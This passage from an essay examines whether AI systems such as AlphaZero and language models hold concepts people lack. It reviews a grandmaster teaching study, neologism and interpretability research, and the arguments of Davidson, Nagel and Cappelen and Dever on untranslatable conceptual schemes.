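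This method does not need people to label positions first, which matters because a search that starts from human labels can find only human concepts. The method may still miss some of AlphaZero's concepts, since a network need not store every concept as a direction in its activations.

### Testing whether a concept is teachable and new

Most of the directions were useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. To test whether a concept was teachable, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. Before training, the student chose the same move as the finished program less than a fifth of the time on positions that illustrated the concept. They trained it to imitate the finished program on some of these positions and tested it on others. The student learned much more from these positions than from random ones in AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6%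 of the candidates.

The test for novelty compared AlphaZero's games with games between grandmasters. The researchers ran both through AlphaZero's network and counted how many independent directions they needed to describe the activations. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games needed 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied, so variety doesn't explain the difference. The researchers then kept a candidate concept only if they could consistently reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones, which eliminated another 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

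This measures what appears in human games when AlphaZero's network processes them, which isn't quite the same as what people know, because a player might understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly a matter of judgment, since any new chess idea will resemble older ones, such as the idea of giving up a piece for a long-term advantage.

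### What four grandmasters gained

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts or said which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
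|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The paper gives the last score as 7 of 15, but the 6-percentage-point gain it reports for that player fits 7 of 16. Together the players went from 13 correct answers to 24, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

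Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. Eight rises, three ties and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, so luck alone is unlikely to explain it. But the study had only four players, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

Anyone who has just studied a dozen surprising moves may start looking for surprising moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it matters less for top players, who look for such moves anyway. They trained the student network on random positions to control for a similar problem, but the human study had no such comparison. If some grandmasters had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games instead, we could tell how much of the gain came from learning particular concepts.

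One puzzle shows what the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a good square near the centre, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moves it further up the board, which provokes Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, which justifies the apparently wasted move. White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade, and have the better position. If the pawn hadn't moved, White would be losing.

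In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two, and called the pawn move "not natural".

### Whether the players and AlphaZero share a concept

A player can choose the same move as AlphaZero for a different reason. Kripke pointed out that any finite list of sums fits more than one rule, and four puzzles likewise fit many chess ideas. Even Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the bishop puzzle and the pawn puzzle have in common from AlphaZero's perspective.

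Better evidence would come from positions where rival ideas lead to different moves. Researchers could put the black pawn back on its original square and see whether the player now rejects the queen sacrifice. They could also ask the player to sort a mix of puzzles from several concepts into groups. If the player sorted new positions the same way AlphaZero's direction does, and knew which changes would make the plan fail, that would be good evidence that the player shares the concept.

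Even so, the players could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them, and one called a plan a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Schut and colleagues suggest that human players have fixed expectations about which ideas matter in which positions, while AlphaZero is more flexible. If so, the players may have lacked the habit of looking for certain plans rather than the ability to understand them.

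The study therefore gives some evidence of concepts that were new to people, but almost none of concepts that people can't grasp. The researchers were unlikely to find any that people can't grasp, because they discarded every concept they couldn't teach to an earlier version of the program.

### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had to learn from examples because nobody had a name for what they were learning. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and argue that we need new words to refer to the machines' concepts and to teach machines ours. A good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word for controlling the length of its answers and another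 for making them more varied.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested the idea further in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new word to a model and trained only the numbers that represent it, on examples such as flattering or incorrect answers. The model could then describe in English what the word meant. To check a description, the researchers substituted it for the new word in the prompt and measured whether it had the same effect. Some of the synonyms that models offered had the same effect, although people would see no connection between the words.

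These odd synonyms are more interesting than the original demonstration, which involved length and variety, concepts people already had. The synonyms suggest that a model can connect words in a way we don't. But someone can use such a word to get shorter answers without understanding why it works, just as you can use a password without knowing what it means.

### What a language model can put into words

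A model may be unable to describe some of its own representations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding those it can put into words. They call it the Jacobian lens, after the Jacobian, a mathematical table of how much each output changes when each input does. The lens measures how an activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). This picks out the concepts the model is ready to express, which the researchers call the J-space. According to Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the J-space lies in a band of intermediate layers.

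Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to a global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe makes information available throughout the brain for speech and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a person who can describe her plan to go shopping but has no access to the processes that adjust her posture.

Humans may still be able to understand what lies outside the J-space. People can't report how their brains keep them upright, but a physiologist can explain much of it. Similarly, researchers described the two paths by which Claude added 36 and 59, though Claude gave a different account. The lens also would not be a good way to search for concepts that humans lack. It works through the words a model might produce, so it could easily miss a concept that no existing word expresses.

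### Davidson on languages we could never translate

All these studies look for concepts that differ from ours in some respects. The American philosopher Donald Davidson asked whether a whole way of thinking could be foreign to us. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues that we can't make sense of the idea:

1. Two groups have different conceptual schemes only if we can't translate their languages into each other.
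2. So a wholly foreign scheme would belong to a language that we couldn't translate at all.
3. To count as a scheme, it would have to organise the world or fit the evidence.
4. Organising the world requires picking out things in it, and a language that picked out the things we do would be one we could begin to translate.
5. Fitting all the evidence amounts to being true.
6. So the foreign language would have to be largely true but untranslatable.
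7. We don't understand what it is for a language to be true apart from translating it into one we know.
8. So we can't make sense of a wholly foreign scheme.

Davidson explains step 4 with a closet. You can organise the shoes and shirts inside it, but if someone told you to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone, you wouldn't know what to do. In support of step 7, he cites the logician Alfred Tarski. We explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" translates the German sentence.

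Davidson also considers a possible way round the argument, in which we might translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might translate Plutonian, although we couldn't translate Plutonian ourselves. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us so, we would have to wonder whether we had translated their statement correctly.

Step 7 seems the weakest. We need a translation to state when a particular sentence is true, but perhaps not to suppose that it is true. Someone who finds an untranslated inscription, for example, can suppose that it is true. Davidson could reply, as with Frege's logical aliens, that this makes sense only because the inscription resembles writing we can read.

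Even if Davidson is right, his argument doesn't rule out a new chess concept. He accepts that one language may have a word with no equivalent word or phrase in another, provided that the two languages pick out the same objects. We can see where translation fails because it works elsewhere. AlphaZero doesn't speak, but we have a similar background for understanding its moves, since we know the pieces, the rules and what counts as winning.

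Davidson denies that evidence can force us to say that someone has different concepts from ours and not just different beliefs. In his example, someone sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, which is another kind of two-masted sailing boat. He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use the word differently. Similarly, we could say that AlphaZero has a new concept of a good sacrifice, or that it has the ordinary one and is better at recognising which sacrifices are good. Davidson thinks that no general principle decides between such descriptions, and the grandmasters' scores don't either.

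### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), accusing him of a form of idealism, the view that what exists depends on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the thesis at issue as roughly the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, then somebody with mental capacities like ours could conceive that it exists.

Nagel imagines a world where everyone permanently has the mind of a nine-year-old. No one there could understand general relativity, but it would still describe how gravity works. If one of them argued that nothing could exist beyond what people like them could conceive, he would be wrong, and Nagel thinks we have no better reason to say this about ourselves. Some beings might understand things we can't, just as we can understand things the nine-year-olds can't. There may be truths beyond us even if no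 such beings exist.

This is a convincing argument about what exists, but it less clearly refutes Davidson, who was asking when we could recognise a language. One can accept that some facts are beyond us and still hold that we would have no reason to call something a language if we could translate none of it. Besides, the nine-year-olds could translate much of what adults say. They would understand an adult who asked for the salt, and could reasonably guess that the same adult's talk about gravity also meant something.

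The example does show that a partial failure of translation could be large and permanent. This is a problem for Husserl's principle that what one subject can know, every subject can in principle know. He could keep the principle by ignoring the limits of the nine-year-olds' minds, but then he would have to ignore the limits of ours too, and nothing AlphaZero had learned would be beyond us in principle.

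The nine-year-olds could also talk about the theory without understanding it. One of them might ask whether the adults' theory of gravity is true, much as someone who can't tell elms from beeches can ask whether a tree is a beech. Her question would be about general relativity, even though no explanation could make her understand it. Similarly, we should be able to refer to a machine's ideas even if we can't understand them.

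### Alien contents

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems could represent things in ways that no human language can express. In one of their examples, people in a community have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system goes through medical records, weather reports, traffic data and much else, and identifies a crucial factor. Its examples of this factor include several hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure.

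The factor might be a disease that nobody had named. It might also cut across our categories so thoroughly that we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for. Even then, we would know that the system was sorting cases by whether they had the factor, so we could try to learn the category from examples, as the grandmasters did. Cappelen and Dever think a system that drew maps could be much harder to understand. If it kept redesigning its own methods, it might end up with a geometry unlike ours and symbols that each depended on all the others for their meaning. We might no longer recognise the results as maps. Even output in English might not have familiar content, since a system could use our words to express something else.

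They argue against Davidson that we might recognise an activity as intelligent sorting and still find that none of our categories matched it. They also point out that his method of translation relies on a speaker's beliefs and desires. An AI system might have neither, or only something like them, so the method could fail even if the system's states represented something. This second point is reasonable, but it also removes one of our usual reasons for thinking there is anything to translate.

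We would therefore need another way to tell whether a system's states had content. Cappelen and Dever suggest looking at what contents do for us, such as helping to explain why people act as they do and letting us change one another's beliefs. This list is based on human beings, so they want a more general version that could also apply to machines. They add that people build AI systems to satisfy human desires, so the systems' relations to us may help us interpret them. In the lifespan example, if doctors reduced the factor wherever the system found it and people lived longer, we would have reason to think the system had found something real.

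These states may also get their content in an unfamiliar way. Metasemantics is the study of what makes words and thoughts mean what they do. "Water" refers to water partly because of how a community has used the word, but AlphaZero learned chess without joining any community of players. If one of its directions represents a weakness near the king, that presumably depends on its training and the games it played against itself. Human players can think about the same weakness, so the content itself wouldn't be foreign. The philosopher Matti Eklund also separates the question of how content is determined from the question of whether it could be alien, and is mainly interested in the second.

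Cappelen and Dever think that even if we can't translate a content, we may still find a corresponding one of our own. They compare "Ouch!", which expresses pain, with "I am in pain", which reports it. Although the two differ in meaning, someone who treated every "Ouch!" as a report would understand a good deal. Similarly, a description of a painting can capture part of what the painting shows.

They also suggest adopting the foreign content by introducing a word for it. A follower of Davidson could object that content we can learn was never wholly foreign. But if "translatable" covers any language we might someday learn to speak, the claim that we can translate every thought is much weaker than it first seemed.

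Suppose we call the factor behind the early deaths "zorp". We could ask whether a particular patient had zorp, and get the answer wrong, without being able to say what the patients, the birds and the weather have in common. In Husserl's terms, we would be thinking of zorp emptily. Somebody would have it present only if they learned to recognise new cases without asking the system.
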